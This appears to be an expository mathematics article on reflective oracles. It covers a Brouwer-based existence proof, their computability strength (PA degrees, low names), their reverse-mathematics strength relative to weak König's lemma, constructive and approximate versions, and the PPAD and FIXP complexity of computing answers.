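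If the liar's query were the only one and L took a single step, the probabilities at level 3 would be multiples of 1/8. The smallest excess would be 1/8, and K = 9 would be enough.

For the stricter tables of Wyeth and colleagues, K must also be large enough that distinct thresholds among the first n queries differ by at least 2/K. Then at most one entry per machine and symbol is strictly between 0 and 1. The two conditions on sums of thresholds hold because a rounded entry of 1 implies p < q_α and a rounded entry of 0 implies p > q_α.

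Because chains of every length exist, the search runs forever and converges to a reflective oracle. This finishes the proof a second way, using the search's backtracking instead of the diagonal subsequence.

### The tools compared with those of the 2015 proof

| | Appendix B of the 2015 paper | Smoothing and a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point theorem | Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg, once | Brouwer, once at each level |
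| Space | the Hilbert cube | [0, 1]ᵏ |
| Map | set-valued, with ties left open | single-valued and continuous |
| Machines that may not halt | a coordinate eval(M) with one-step conditions | truncated runs |
| Source of the cutoffs | eval at the fixed point | limits of q |
| Use of compactness | a hypothesis of the theorem | a convergent subsequence |

The two proofs differ partly in how much they leave to a general theorem. Glicksberg proved the infinite-dimensional theorem by applying Kakutani's theorem to finite-dimensional approximations and taking a limit. Kakutani had proved his theorem by approximating a set-valued map with continuous maps, applying Brouwer's theorem to each and taking a limit. The smoothing proof carries out both approximations at once, and only for the map that needs them. Appendix B is shorter for readers who already have the general theorem.

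The choice between Brouwer's theorem and Kakutani's matters more for a machine-checked proof. *Brouwer Fixpoint*, by Harrison and Himmelmann, proves Brouwer's theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle, using Kuhn's combinatorial argument. *Kakutani fixed-point theorem*, an entry in a list of problems for Lean, states that Kakutani's theorem is missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library.

The smoothing proof does not need the axiom of choice. The fixed points at each level form a nonempty closed subset of the cube, so we can choose one by minimizing the first entry, then the second among the points that remain, and so on. To choose the subsequence, we can take the smallest possible limit in each coordinate in turn, always using the earliest suitable level. This defines a specific oracle, but the proof is not constructive, because finding the smallest limit of any subsequence requires information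 about all the terms of the original sequence.

The same proof works for the more general theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues, which fixes the answers to queries outside a set R. We hold those entries of the table constant at every level and apply the smoothed rule to the rest. The map is still continuous, and the limit argument for queries in R does not change.

In Appendix B, eval(M) = eval(N) whenever M takes a deterministic step to N, but the limits of q can violate this. Let Cⱼ be a machine that outputs 1 after exactly j steps. For k ≥ 4, the level-k fixed point's answer to (Cⱼ, 3/4) is 1 if k ≥ j and 0 if k < j, so these queries reveal the level. Suppose the subsequence consists of powers of 2 and the list puts short programs early. Then a machine B can make this query for j = 5, 9, 17 and so on, each one more than a power of 2. The first answer of 0 determines k, and B then waits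 until step k to output 1. At late levels, q(B) = 1, but a machine that takes one step to reach B runs out of time just before the output, so its value is 1/2. With the limit oracle neither machine halts, so both cutoffs are allowed.

We can fix this by changing the truncation so that each run ends with probability 1/k before every step, and after k² steps at the latest. Starting one step later then changes the output probabilities by an amount that tends to zero as k grows, so the limits satisfy all the one-step conditions. The limit of the tables and the limits of q together form a fixed point of the set-valued map in Appendix B, obtained from Brouwer's theorem alone.

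### From reflective oracles back to Brouwer's theorem

*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) instead derives Brouwer's theorem from the existence of reflective oracles. Let f be a continuous map from [0, 1]ⁿ to itself. The post first encodes f in an ordinary deterministic oracle, which records how f maps boxes with rational corners. It then takes a reflective oracle for machines that can also query the deterministic oracle.

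The post uses n machines M₁, …, Mₙ that have access to one another's source code. It gets this self-reference from a diagonal argument due to Lawvere, but Kleene's recursion theorem also works. Each machine uses the reflective oracle to narrow down the cutoffs v₁, …, vₙ of all n machines, and Mᵢ outputs 1 with probability equal to the i-th coordinate of f(v₁, …, vₙ). Mᵢ does this by drawing a random number bit by bit until the bits determine whether the number is above or below that coordinate. Since f is continuous, rough bounds on the cutoffs give rough bounds on f, so the machine almost surely halts. Its cutoff then equals its probability of outputting 1, so (v₁, …, vₙ) is a fixed point of f.

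A one-dimensional example is f(v) = 1 − v². The machine draws two samples, each equal to 1 with probability v, its own cutoff, and outputs 0 only if both are 1. The cutoff must satisfy v = 1 − v², so v = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. This differs from D's answer probability of 0.707 because D queries only the threshold 1/2 and never obtains the cutoff.

The post calls its derivation of Brouwer's theorem circular, because the existence of reflective oracles rests on Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's. The smoothing proof reduces this circularity by replacing Kakutani's theorem with Brouwer's theorem and a diagonal argument. It works unchanged for machines with access to any fixed deterministic oracle, since a call to such an oracle is another deterministic step. Brouwer's theorem and the diagonal argument therefore show that reflective oracles exist relative to every ordinary oracle,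 and the existence of these reflective oracles implies Brouwer's theorem. Any existence proof this general that avoided Brouwer's theorem would contain a new proof of it.

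## How uncomputable a reflective oracle must be

The search described earlier converges to a reflective oracle, but it gives no bound on its current error. No algorithm can compute such a bound, because no reflective oracle is computable. Some reflective oracles are still much weaker than a halting oracle, and the minimum strength is a well-known level in computability theory.

A program can access an oracle by querying it or by reading a name of it. A name is a table of rational approximations, to every precision, of all the oracle's answer probabilities. A program with a name can look up O(M, p) to within 1/100 and find the same number every time, while a program that only queries the oracle receives random 0s and 1s.

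### No reflective oracle has a computable name

No program can compute a name of a reflective oracle O. Suppose one could, and let M be the machine that uses it to approximate O(M, 1/2) to within 1/3, then outputs 0 if the approximation is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. M makes no oracle calls, flips no coins and always halts, but either output leads to a contradiction. If M outputs 0, then O(M, 1/2) must be 0, so the approximation was at most 1/3 and M should have output 1. If M outputs 1, then O(M, 1/2) must be 1, so the approximation was at least 2/3 and M should have output 0. Leike and colleagues mention that an argument of this kind works but don't write it out.

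The liar L doesn't cause this contradiction because it receives only one random answer, and taking more samples wouldn't cause it either. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about itself 101 times at threshold 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the majority answer. As the probability x that the oracle answers 1 rises from 0 to 1, the machine's probability of outputting 1 falls continuously from 1 to 0, and it equals 1/2 at x = 1/2. The oracle can therefore still answer consistently by returning 1 with probability 1/2.

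A program can produce a name by sampling, with a small risk of error. It estimates the entries one after another, taking enough samples to keep the chance of error below 1/200 for the first, 1/400 for the second, and so on, so the whole table is correct with probability at least 99%. But two runs will usually produce different names of the same oracle. Kusum deals with a similar problem, which arises when a program requests a predictor's probabilities, by having the program store each approximation and reuse it whenever the same request comes up, so that a single run works from a single name.

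### Halting

Corollary 7 of Leike and colleagues states that reflective oracles are not halting oracles. More precisely, no machine T satisfies the following for every program p and every reflective oracle: T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 if p halts and below 1/2 if it doesn't. As printed, this is false. A machine that runs p and outputs 1 if p halts meets both conditions without using the oracle, since it outputs 1 with probability 0 when p runs forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* repeats the wording. The proof needs a different second condition, that T outputs 0 with probability above 1/2 when p runs forever, and with that change the corollary is correct.

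The corrected proof takes a limit-computable reflective oracle O and supposes that T exists. When asked at threshold 1/2 about Tₚ, which is T with input p, O must always answer 1 if p halts and 0 if it doesn't, so a machine can use O to decide halting without any randomness. The machine can then compute O's answer probabilities. It goes through the guesses that converge to a given probability and stops at the first one from which no later guess differs by more than 1/10. Checking this for each guess is a halting question. A machine could therefore compute O's answer probability about itself and do the opposite, as M did above, which is a contradiction.

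The proof uses only one oracle, so it shows that no limit-computable reflective oracle allows any machine to decide halting, but other reflective oracles do. As shown earlier, the theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues lets us choose the cutoffs of machines that loop forever without calling the oracle. For each program p, let Zₚ be such a machine with p written on its tape, and set its cutoff to 1 if p halts and to 0 otherwise. A machine can then decide whether p halts with the single query (Zₚ, 1/2). The same method can encode any other set of whole numbers, so there is no upper limit on how uncomputable a reflective oracle can be.

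### The lower bound: consistent guessing

The consistent guessing problem is about all programs that make no oracle calls and either output 0, output 1 or run forever. A solution assigns each program a guess, 0 or 1, that equals its output if it has one. Either guess is acceptable for a program that runs forever.

Any name of a reflective oracle solves this problem. For a program N, we can look up O(N, 1/2) to within 1/3 and round the result to 0 or 1. If N outputs 0 or 1, then O(N, 1/2) equals that output, and so does the rounded value. Sampling also works if we query the oracle about each N only once and store the answer. Different runs may give different answers for programs that never halt, but every run produces a consistent table.

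No program can solve the problem by itself, because another program could compute the guess about itself and output the opposite. A program that can also flip coins still has probability 0 of producing a consistent table of guesses. Diamondstone, Dzhafarov and Soare (2010), in *Π⁰₁ Classes, Peano Arithmetic, Randomness, and Computable Domination*, state that if a Martin-Löf random sequence (one that passes every effective test of randomness) can compute such a table, it can also compute the halting problem. A sequence of coin flips is Martin-Löf random with probability 1 and computes the halting problem with probability 0.

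A Turing degree is a class of sets or functions that programs can compute from one another. The degrees that can solve the consistent guessing problem are the PA degrees, named after Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can extend these axioms to a consistent theory that decides every sentence. A solution to the consistent guessing problem is enough to build such a theory, one sentence at a time. For each sentence ψ, a program searches for contradictions from ψ and from its negation, given the axioms and the earlier decisions. It outputs 0 if it first finds a contradiction from ψ, and 1 if it first finds one from the negation. If the guess about this program is 1, we add ψ to the theory, and otherwise we add its negation. If only one choice is consistent, the program finds the contradiction in the other, so the guess is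 right. Diamondstone and colleagues also prove the converse, that any such theory can be used to solve the consistent guessing problem, and give several other characterisations of the PA degrees.

### The upper bound: a tree of oracles

If an oracle is not reflective, a program can detect this from good enough approximations of finitely many answer probabilities, because the violation already appears in runs of some finite length, as in the earlier limit arguments. A set is effectively closed if a program can detect every non-member in this way. A set of infinite 0–1 sequences is effectively closed exactly when it consists of the infinite paths through some computable tree.

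The search provides a suitable tree for reflective oracles, whose nodes are finite chains of partially reflective tables, each extending the one before. By the earlier arguments, every infinite chain is a name of a reflective oracle, and rounding any reflective oracle gives such a chain. A table of level k has at most 3ᵏ(2ᵏ⁺¹ + 1) extensions, which is 15 at level 1 and 81 at level 2. Numbering these extensions in binary turns the chains into paths through a tree of 0s and 1s.

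A consistent guess is enough to compute an infinite path through this tree, starting at the root. At each node, we guess the output of a program that searches for a depth the tree reaches above one child but not the other, then outputs the child with the deeper subtree. The path continues to the guessed child. If only one child lies on an infinite path, the program eventually outputs that child, so the guess is correct. If both do, either guess works. Diamondstone and colleagues give this argument for computable trees in general.

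A Turing degree can compute a name of some reflective oracle if and only if it is a PA degree. Leike and colleagues do not state this equivalence, but it follows from their finite check and the standard theorem about trees. The stricter tables of Wyeth and colleagues also have a finite check, so the result extends to step reflective oracles with any finite alphabet.

The tree also gives a second proof of the corrected Corollary 7. Suppose a machine T answers a yes/no question correctly with probability above 1/2, whichever reflective oracle it uses. Then for each input, the tree has a finite level at which T's truncated runs give the correct output with probability above 1/2 for every surviving chain. Otherwise the chains where this fails would form an infinite tree, whose infinite paths would be reflective oracles with which T fails. An ordinary program can therefore check the levels one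 by one until every surviving chain gives the same output a probability above 1/2. So any question that a single machine can decide with every reflective oracle is computable without an oracle, which excludes the halting problem.

### A low reflective oracle

A set A is low if the halting problem for programs that can consult A is computable from the ordinary halting problem. A low set cannot compute the halting problem. If it could, the halting problem would let us decide halting for programs that consult the halting problem itself, which is impossible by the usual diagonal argument.

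The low basis theorem, which Jockusch and Soare published in 1972, states that every infinite computable tree of 0s and 1s has a low infinite path. Maia's *A Proof of the Low Basis Theorem* (2023) gives a two-page proof. The proof goes through a list of all programs that can consult a sequence, keeping an infinite computable tree throughout. For each program, it examines the part of the current tree on which the program has not yet halted.

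- If this part is infinite, keep only this part. The program then never halts on any remaining infinite path.
- If it is finite, keep the current tree. The program then halts on every infinite path.

A halting oracle can decide which case holds, because a tree is finite exactly when a search finds a level with no nodes. By compactness, some path lies in all the trees. The halting oracle can also decide which programs halt when they use this path as an oracle, so the path is low.

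Applying the theorem to the tree of chains gives a reflective oracle with a low name. No machine that samples this oracle can decide halting, because a program using the name could then decide it too, which is impossible for a low name. The program would compute ever better lower bounds on the machine's output probabilities and wait until the bound for one output exceeds 1/2.

Other basis theorems in the survey by Diamondstone and colleagues give reflective oracles that are weak in different ways. One gives a name such that every function computable from it grows no faster than some function computable without an oracle. Such a name cannot be limit computable, because any limit-computable sequence that isn't computable can be used to compute some faster-growing function. Another theorem gives two reflective oracles with names such that any set computable from each of them is computable without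 an oracle.

### A name can contain more than its oracle

The search of Leike and colleagues doesn't find a low name. If it tries its options in a fixed order, the chain it settles on computes the halting problem. To see this, take any program e and let B be a machine that runs e and, if e halts after s steps, runs the search for s stages. B then looks up the current entry for the query (B, 1/2) in the table at level n, where n ≥ 2 is large enough for this query to be on the list. B outputs 0 if the entry is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

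If the first n tables were final after s stages, the entry would be within 2⁻ⁿ of O(B, 1/2). The oracle would then be wrong about B, because an entry above 1/2 is too far from 0 and an entry of at most 1/2 is too far from 1. Therefore e either halts before the first n tables are final or never halts. Someone who knows the final chain can run the search until its first n tables match that chain. Those tables are then final, so if e hasn't halted by then, it never will.

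This is compatible with the corrected Corollary 7, although the oracle here is limit computable. The final chain records both the oracle and a particular series of roundings, which a machine cannot recover by sampling the oracle. The machine can produce some name of the oracle with probability 99%. If one program could extract the halting problem from every name of this oracle, the machine could run it on that name and decide halting with probability at least 99%.

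The argument extends to every reflective oracle O. Suppose one program could turn all the names of O into the same sequence α, and another could compute a name of O from α. A sampling machine could then produce any chosen bit of α with probability at least 99%. A second machine could read that bit without any randomness by querying O about the sampling machine at threshold 1/2. The second machine could therefore use α to compute O's answer probability for a query about itself and output the opposite, which is again a contradiction. So no single sequence of bits contains exactly the information in a reflective oracle.

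Such points of the Hilbert cube are called non-total in Joseph Miller's theory of continuous degrees, which *The Brouwer invariance theorems in reverse mathematics* (2020) summarises. Miller proved that every non-total point computes a fixed sequence of PA degree. For a reflective oracle, this means that the same table of consistent guesses can be recovered from every name. Rounding the answer probabilities doesn't always give the same table, because a probability of 1/2 can round differently under different names.

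### Weak König's lemma

Weak König's lemma states that every infinite tree of 0s and 1s has an infinite path. In reverse mathematics, which studies the axioms that theorems need, the lemma is the main axiom of the system WKL₀. The base system, RCA₀, proves roughly what one can prove using computable constructions. The lemma fails if only computable sets exist, because some computable infinite trees of this kind have no computable infinite path.

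Shioji and Tanaka's *Fixed Point Theory in Weak Second-Order Arithmetic* (1988; journal version 1990) proves that Brouwer's theorem for the unit square is equivalent to weak König's lemma over RCA₀, as does Simpson's textbook on reverse mathematics. The one-dimensional theorem needs only RCA₀. Kawai's *Constructive equivalence between Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and weak König's lemma* (2026) derives the lemma from Brouwer's theorem by building, for any infinite tree, a continuous map of the square whose fixed points encode infinite paths through the tree. *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues, 2012) shows that in every dimension from two up, finding a fixed point and finding such a path are computably equivalent tasks.

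The existence of reflective oracles has the same strength as weak König's lemma if it covers machines that can also consult any given set A. If A encodes an infinite binary tree, a reflective oracle for these machines gives consistent guesses for all their programs, and following these guesses gives an infinite path through the tree. Conversely, WKL₀ proves Brouwer's theorem, which supplies chains of every finite length, and weak König's lemma then gives an infinite chain. These steps carry out the earlier arguments inside a weak system and are not a published theorem about reflective oracles.

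The extra set A is necessary. If the only sets are those computable from a fixed set P of PA degree, then one of them is a name of a reflective oracle for ordinary machines. But weak König's lemma fails, because some infinite tree computable from P has no path computable from P.

In this setting, the two ways of finishing the proof from Brouwer's theorem need axioms of different strength. The diagonal argument uses convergent subsequences, and Shioji and Tanaka report Harvey Friedman's result that ACA₀ is equivalent to the statement that every sequence in [0, 1] has a convergent subsequence. The route through finite chains needs only the weaker system WKL₀. For statements of the form "for every n there is an m such that …", where the condition on n and m is checkable, WKL₀ proves no more than primitive recursive arithmetic, which is often taken to capture finitary reasoning.

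Weak König's lemma also removes the circularity from the earlier derivation of Brouwer's theorem from reflective oracles. Kawai uses Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial fact about labelled triangulations, to prove that for any positive distance, a continuous map from a simplex to itself moves some point by less than that distance. The same holds for cubes. These approximate fixed points are enough to build the finite chains, since an entry very close to 1 still rounds to 1. Weak König's lemma turns the chains into a reflective oracle, relative to any set A, and the earlier derivation then gives Brouwer's theorem.

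### The axiom of choice

Leike and colleagues say that the 2015 existence proof is non-constructive and uses the axiom of choice. It is non-constructive in at least one sense, since no proof can provide an algorithm for a reflective oracle. It uses the axiom of choice only if it cites Tychonoff's theorem for arbitrary products, which is equivalent to the axiom, but the proof needs the theorem only for a countable product of unit intervals.

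That product can be proved compact without the axiom of choice. Suppose a collection of open sets covers the Hilbert cube but no finite part of the collection does. Cut the cube in half along the first coordinate. At least one half has no finite subcover, so take the lower half if it has none, and the upper half otherwise. Continue in the same way, cutting along every coordinate infinitely often. The resulting boxes shrink to a single point, which lies in some open set of the collection. That set contains a neighbourhood of the point that restricts only finitely many coordinates, so it contains one of the boxes, which contradicts the box having no finite subcover. The rule for picking a half determines every step, so the proof needs no arbitrary choices. Shioji and Tanaka state that the compactness of this product is equivalent to weak König's lemma.

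The fixed-point theorem doesn't reintroduce the axiom of choice. In Glicksberg's argument, the approximate fixed points for each neighbourhood V form a nonempty closed set, and these sets shrink as V does. By compactness, all the sets share a point, so the proof doesn't need to choose a point from each.

A general argument also shows that the axiom of choice is unnecessary here. A reflective oracle exists if and only if there are acceptable chains of every finite length, which is a statement about whole numbers. Gödel's work on the constructible universe shows that any statement about whole numbers that can be proved from the usual axioms of set theory with choice can also be proved without choice.

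## Constructive and approximate versions

In constructive mathematics, a proof that something exists must provide a method for finding it. The usual informal standard is the analyst Errett Bishop's system. In *Kakutani's Fixed Point Theorem in Constructive Mathematics*, Hendtlass (2016) describes it as mathematics with intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false, plus a weak form of the axiom of choice. In this system, a proof that some x has a property contains an algorithm that constructs x and another that verifies the property. If x is a real number, the first algorithm must give rational approximations to any requested precision. Kusum calls these approximations a Cauchy name.

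### Why the full theorem has no constructive proof

A reflective oracle is a table of real numbers, so a proof in Bishop's system that one exists would contain a program for computing every entry to any precision. That program would compute a name of the oracle, but no reflective oracle has a computable name, so every proof of the full theorem must be non-constructive. Wyeth and colleagues describe the 2015 fixed-point argument as non-constructive.

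Constructive mathematicians sometimes prove only that an object cannot fail to exist. Bishop's system also cannot prove this weaker result for reflective oracles, because the system is compatible with the assumption that every function is computable, and under that assumption there is no reflective oracle.

The difficulty already arises with single queries about machines that never call the oracle. Let N be a program that outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever, and let K be a machine that works in rounds. In each round, K flips a fair coin. On tails, it outputs the result of another flip and stops. On heads, it runs N for one more step, and if N halts, K outputs what N output and stops. K halts with probability 1. If N halts at step s, then P(K = 1) is 1/2 + 2⁻ˢ⁻¹ if N outputs 1 and 1/2 − 2⁻ˢ⁻¹ if N outputs 0. If N never halts, P(K = 1) is exactly 1/2.

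The answer to (K, 1/2) must therefore equal N's output whenever N has one. A method that approximated an acceptable answer for every such K would solve the consistent guessing problem, which no program can do. We can approximate P(K = 1) as closely as we like, but if it equals 1/2, we can't confirm that from approximations alone.

Hendtlass finds the same obstacle in Kakutani's theorem, which in Bishop's system is equivalent to the "lesser limited principle of omniscience". Under this principle, any infinite sequence of 0s and 1s with at most one 1 has either all its even-numbered terms or all its odd-numbered terms equal to 0. This is obvious in classical logic, but a program that has seen only 0s so far has no basis for choosing between the two.

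### Exact answers for finitely many queries

Now let R be a finite, closed and bounded set of queries about machines that always halt and flip a limited number of coins. Each output probability Pᵢ(x) is then a polynomial with rational coefficients in the answer probabilities x₁, …, xₙ. Instead of running a Nash equilibrium algorithm on the game of Fallenstein and colleagues, we can solve for the answers directly. A table is reflective on R if and only if, for every i,

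- 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1,
- (1 − xᵢ) · (Pᵢ(x) − pᵢ) ≤ 0, and
- xᵢ · (pᵢ − Pᵢ(x)) ≤ 0.

The second condition forces xᵢ = 1 if Pᵢ(x) > pᵢ, and the third forces xᵢ = 0 if Pᵢ(x) < pᵢ. If Pᵢ(x) = pᵢ, both conditions hold automatically.

Tarski found an algorithm that decides whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients has a real solution. If it does, an algorithm can find a solution in algebraic numbers, which are roots of polynomials with integer coefficients. A program can store an algebraic number exactly, as a polynomial and an interval that contains only one of its roots. It can also decide whether two such numbers are equal, a kind of decision that was impossible for K.

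Here is a constructive proof that the system always has a solution. Consider the map that replaces each xᵢ by

xᵢ + Pᵢ(x) − pᵢ,

or by 0 or 1 if this falls below 0 or above 1. The map is continuous, and its fixed points are exactly the reflective tables, since xᵢ can stay where it is only if Pᵢ(x) = pᵢ or if xᵢ is already at the end towards which the map pushes it. Brouwer's theorem is not constructive, but it has a constructive approximate version, which finds a point that the map moves by less than any given η > 0. At such a point, the left sides of the second and third conditions are at most η. The smallest violation that any table can achieve is an algebraic number, which Tarski's method can compute. It is below every positive η, so it is 0.

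For example, let A be a machine that queries (A, 1/2) and (B, 1/2), outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. Let B flip a fair coin. On heads, B queries (A, 1/2) twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 1. On tails, it queries (B, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. If x and y are the answer probabilities for A and B, then

P(A = 1) = 1 − xy and P(B = 1) = 1/2 + (x² − y)/2.

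If y were less than x², P(B = 1) would exceed 1/2, so y would have to be 1, which is not less than x². If y were greater than x², y would have to be 0, which is not greater than x². So y = x², and P(A = 1) = 1 − x³. As with the liar, this probability must equal 1/2, so x³ = 1/2. The only solution is x = 1/∛2, about 0.794, and y = 1/∛4, about 0.630. A program can store x as the root of 2x³ − 1 between 0 and 1.

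B's query about itself forces y to equal x². The same kind of self-referential query can force an answer probability to equal any probability with which a machine can output 1, so queries can be used to do arithmetic.

### Hendtlass's constructive Kakutani theorem

The algebraic method needs polynomials with known coefficients. A constructive fixed-point theorem can handle other continuous output probabilities, but it requires a quantitative form of continuity. In the proof of the approximate Brouwer theorem, a combinatorial search takes δ and ε and finds either a point that the map moves by less than ε, or two points within δ of each other whose images are more than ε apart. The proof needs uniform continuity to supply, for each ε, a δ that rules out the second outcome.

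A closed graph determines what happens in the limit, but it doesn't give a number for how close two points have to be. Hendtlass illustrates the problem with a map that has the same graph as the truth-teller T. Its value is {0} to the left of 1/2, {1} to the right, and [0, 1] at 1/2. A constructive proof can't always decide which of these cases applies, so Hendtlass defines the map by drawing its graph as three line segments.

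The textbook alternative to a closed graph is upper hemicontinuity, which requires that for each point x and each ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that if y is within δ of x, then U(y) lies within ε of U(x). Suppose we know a number a only through approximations, and let x = 1/2 + |a|. If a is not 0, U(x) is {1}, while U(1/2) is [0, 1], so for small ε any valid δ is at most |a|. Given δ, a good enough approximation to a would therefore settle whether a is 0, which no constructive method can do for every a. Uniform hemicontinuity, which requires one δ to work for every x, fails for this map even classically, because x can be arbitrarily close to 1/2 without equaling it. The hypothesis therefore has to be stronger than a closed graph but weaker than uniform hemicontinuity.

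Hendtlass's replacement is a condition on the whole graph. A set-valued map U is approximable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, whenever (x, u) and (x′, u′) are points on the graph of U with x and x′ within δ of each other, the whole line segment joining the two points stays within ε of the graph. For the truth-teller's graph, δ = ε works, because a segment that crosses the jump stays within δ of the vertical bar. Without the bar, the middle of such a segment could be almost 1/2 away from the graph, however small δ was.

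The theorem concerns an approximable map U on a totally bounded subset S of n-dimensional space whose closure is convex. (A set is totally bounded if, for every ε > 0, finitely many of its points come within ε of all the others.) For every ε > 0, some x in S lies within ε of its own set U(x). The proof has four steps:

1. Extend the condition on segments from two nearby points of the graph to weighted averages of several.
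2. Lay a fine grid over S, choose a point of U(x) at each grid point x, and interpolate between them to get a continuous function g.
3. Use the approximate Brouwer theorem to find a y with g(y) close to y.
4. The pair (y, g(y)) is a weighted average of nearby points of the graph, so it is close to some (x, u) with u in U(x). Then x and u are close to each other.

In classical mathematics, every map that satisfies the hypotheses of Kakutani's theorem is approximable. Hendtlass recovers the exact theorem by taking approximate fixed points with smaller and smaller errors and using weak König's lemma to find a convergent subsequence.

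### Approximately reflective oracles

An oracle is approximately reflective on R, with error ε, if for every query (M, p) in R

- P(M = 1) > p + ε implies O(M, p) = 1, and
- P(M = 1) < p − ε implies O(M, p) = 0.

The oracle may give either answer when the true probability is within ε of the threshold. This removes the difficulty with K, since a program can compute P(K = 1) to within ε and compare the result with 1/2.

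Hendtlass's theorem yields such oracles for every finite, closed and bounded R whose machines always halt. Let φ_ε map x to the box whose i-th side is {1} if Pᵢ(x) > pᵢ + ε, {0} if Pᵢ(x) < pᵢ − ε, and [0, 1] otherwise. If each machine makes at most B calls, changing every answer probability by at most δ changes each output probability by at most Bδ, because each call's answer differs with probability at most δ.

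A second version of Hendtlass's theorem requires less than approximability. Its condition applies only to segments between points of a fine grid, and at those points it allows a smaller map whose graph lies inside the original graph. We can take φ_{ε/2} as the smaller map and δ = ε/(2B). Let x and x′ be grid points within δ of each other, with u in φ_{ε/2}(x) and u′ in φ_{ε/2}(x′), and let z be a point between x and x′. If Pᵢ(z) > pᵢ + ε, then Pᵢ is above pᵢ + ε/2 at both grid points, so uᵢ and u′ᵢ are both 1. The same reasoning works for 0. Both u and u′ are therefore in φ_ε(z), and since that box is convex, the segment between (x, u) and (x′, u′) lies in the graph of φ_ε. Hendtlass pairs ε with ε/2 in the same way in a constructive proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem.

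For any η > 0, the theorem now gives a table x whose distance from φ_ε(x) is less than η. We take η to be at most ε/B and below 1/2, then round entries above 1 − η to 1 and entries below η to 0. Rounding changes output probabilities by at most ε, so the rounded table is approximately reflective with error 2ε.

The restriction to finitely many queries is essential. Suppose a program computed a name of an oracle that was approximately reflective on all queries with some error below 1/2. The machine M that computes O(M, 1/2) to within 1/3 and outputs the opposite would output 1 with probability 0 or 1. Both values differ from the threshold by 1/2, which is more than the error, so the oracle's answer would have to match M's output, contradicting the definition of M. With an error of exactly 1/2, the task is trivial because the oracle can answer 1 at every threshold below 1/2 and 0 at every other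 threshold.

### How hard the answers are to find

Computable answers can still be impractical to compute. Complexity theorists classify equilibrium problems with two main classes, PPAD for approximate solutions and FIXP for exact ones.

Papadimitriou defined the complexity class PPAD in 1994. Its basic problem uses a huge directed graph, described by a short program, in which each node has at most one incoming and one outgoing link. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end, which must exist. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) reports that Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved that finding a Nash equilibrium with four or more players is PPAD-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in the class. They allowed exponentially small errors because exact equilibria may involve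 irrational probabilities. Other proofs soon extended the result to three players and then to two.

Etessami and Yannakakis defined the class FIXP, which contains the problems of finding an exact fixed point of a function computed by a circuit of arithmetic operations, maxima and minima. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) states that addition, multiplication, maximum and rational constants are enough, and that finding an exact Nash equilibrium with three players is FIXP-complete. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) notes that the class shrinks to PPAD if variables can't be multiplied together. A Turing machine can't print an irrational number in full, so one discrete version of a FIXP problem is to compute the first k binary digits of some solution, as *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Markets under Leontief and PLC Utilities* (2014)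 explains.

Finding exact answers for a finite set of queries is also FIXP-complete, provided that the input gives each output probability as a short arithmetic formula. The problem is in FIXP because such a circuit can compute the map xᵢ + Pᵢ(x) − pᵢ, cut off at 0 and 1. In *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization*, Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues (2021) build a much more general component of this kind, which solves convex optimisation problems. They call it a "pseudogate" because it only has to work correctly at a fixed point. The problem is FIXP-hard because the queries of Theorem 4.1, extended to players who compare several actions one at a time, can encode any three-player game. Adding a query like B's for each action makes each equilibrium probability appear as an entry in the table.

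An approximately reflective table may be far from every exact one. Let M behave like the liar with probability 1/100 and otherwise flip a fair coin. If x is the answer probability for (M, 1/2), then P(M = 1) = 1/2 + (1/2 − x)/100. The only exact solution is x = 1/2, but with an allowed error of 0.01, every x from 0 to 1 is acceptable. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues distinguish weak approximations, which nearly satisfy the conditions, from strong approximations, which are close to an exact solution. The complexity class for finding weak approximations is typically PPAD, and for strong approximations it is typically FIXP.

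The weak version for finite query sets is in PPAD. The cut-off map is easy to evaluate and its output changes at most B + 1 times as fast as its input, so finding an approximate fixed point is a standard PPAD problem. *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points* (2022) proves that a general approximate version of Kakutani's problem is PPAD-complete.

For a lower bound with a definite error, we can use generalized circuits, which are networks of gates, possibly with loops, whose values lie between 0 and 1 and need only be correct to within ε. Their comparison gate has to be right only when its two inputs differ by more than ε. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) calls this a "brittle comparator", and an approximately reflective oracle has the same freedom near a threshold. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability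 for Generalized Circuits*, proved that finding consistent values is PPAD-complete for every constant error below 1/6 and takes polynomial time from 1/6 upwards. Their hardness proof uses four types of gate. One query at threshold 1/2 can imitate each of them, where z is the answer probability for that query and x and y are those for the gate's inputs:

| Gate | What the machine does | Chance of output 1 |
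|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | outputs 1 | 1 |
| x − y, or 0 if negative | picks one of four options at random: the answer for x, the opposite of the answer for y, the opposite of the answer about itself, or 0 | 1/2 + (x − y − z)/4 |
| Is x < y? | picks at random between the answer for y and the opposite of the answer for x | 1/2 + (y − x)/2 |
| x or y | outputs 1 if either answer is 1 | x + y − xy |

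If the oracle has error ε, subtraction is correct to within 4ε and the other gates are at least as accurate. Finding an approximately reflective table is therefore PPAD-hard for every constant error below 1/24, even if each machine makes at most two calls. The argument does not determine how hard the problem is for errors between 1/24 and 1/2, the error at which it becomes trivial.

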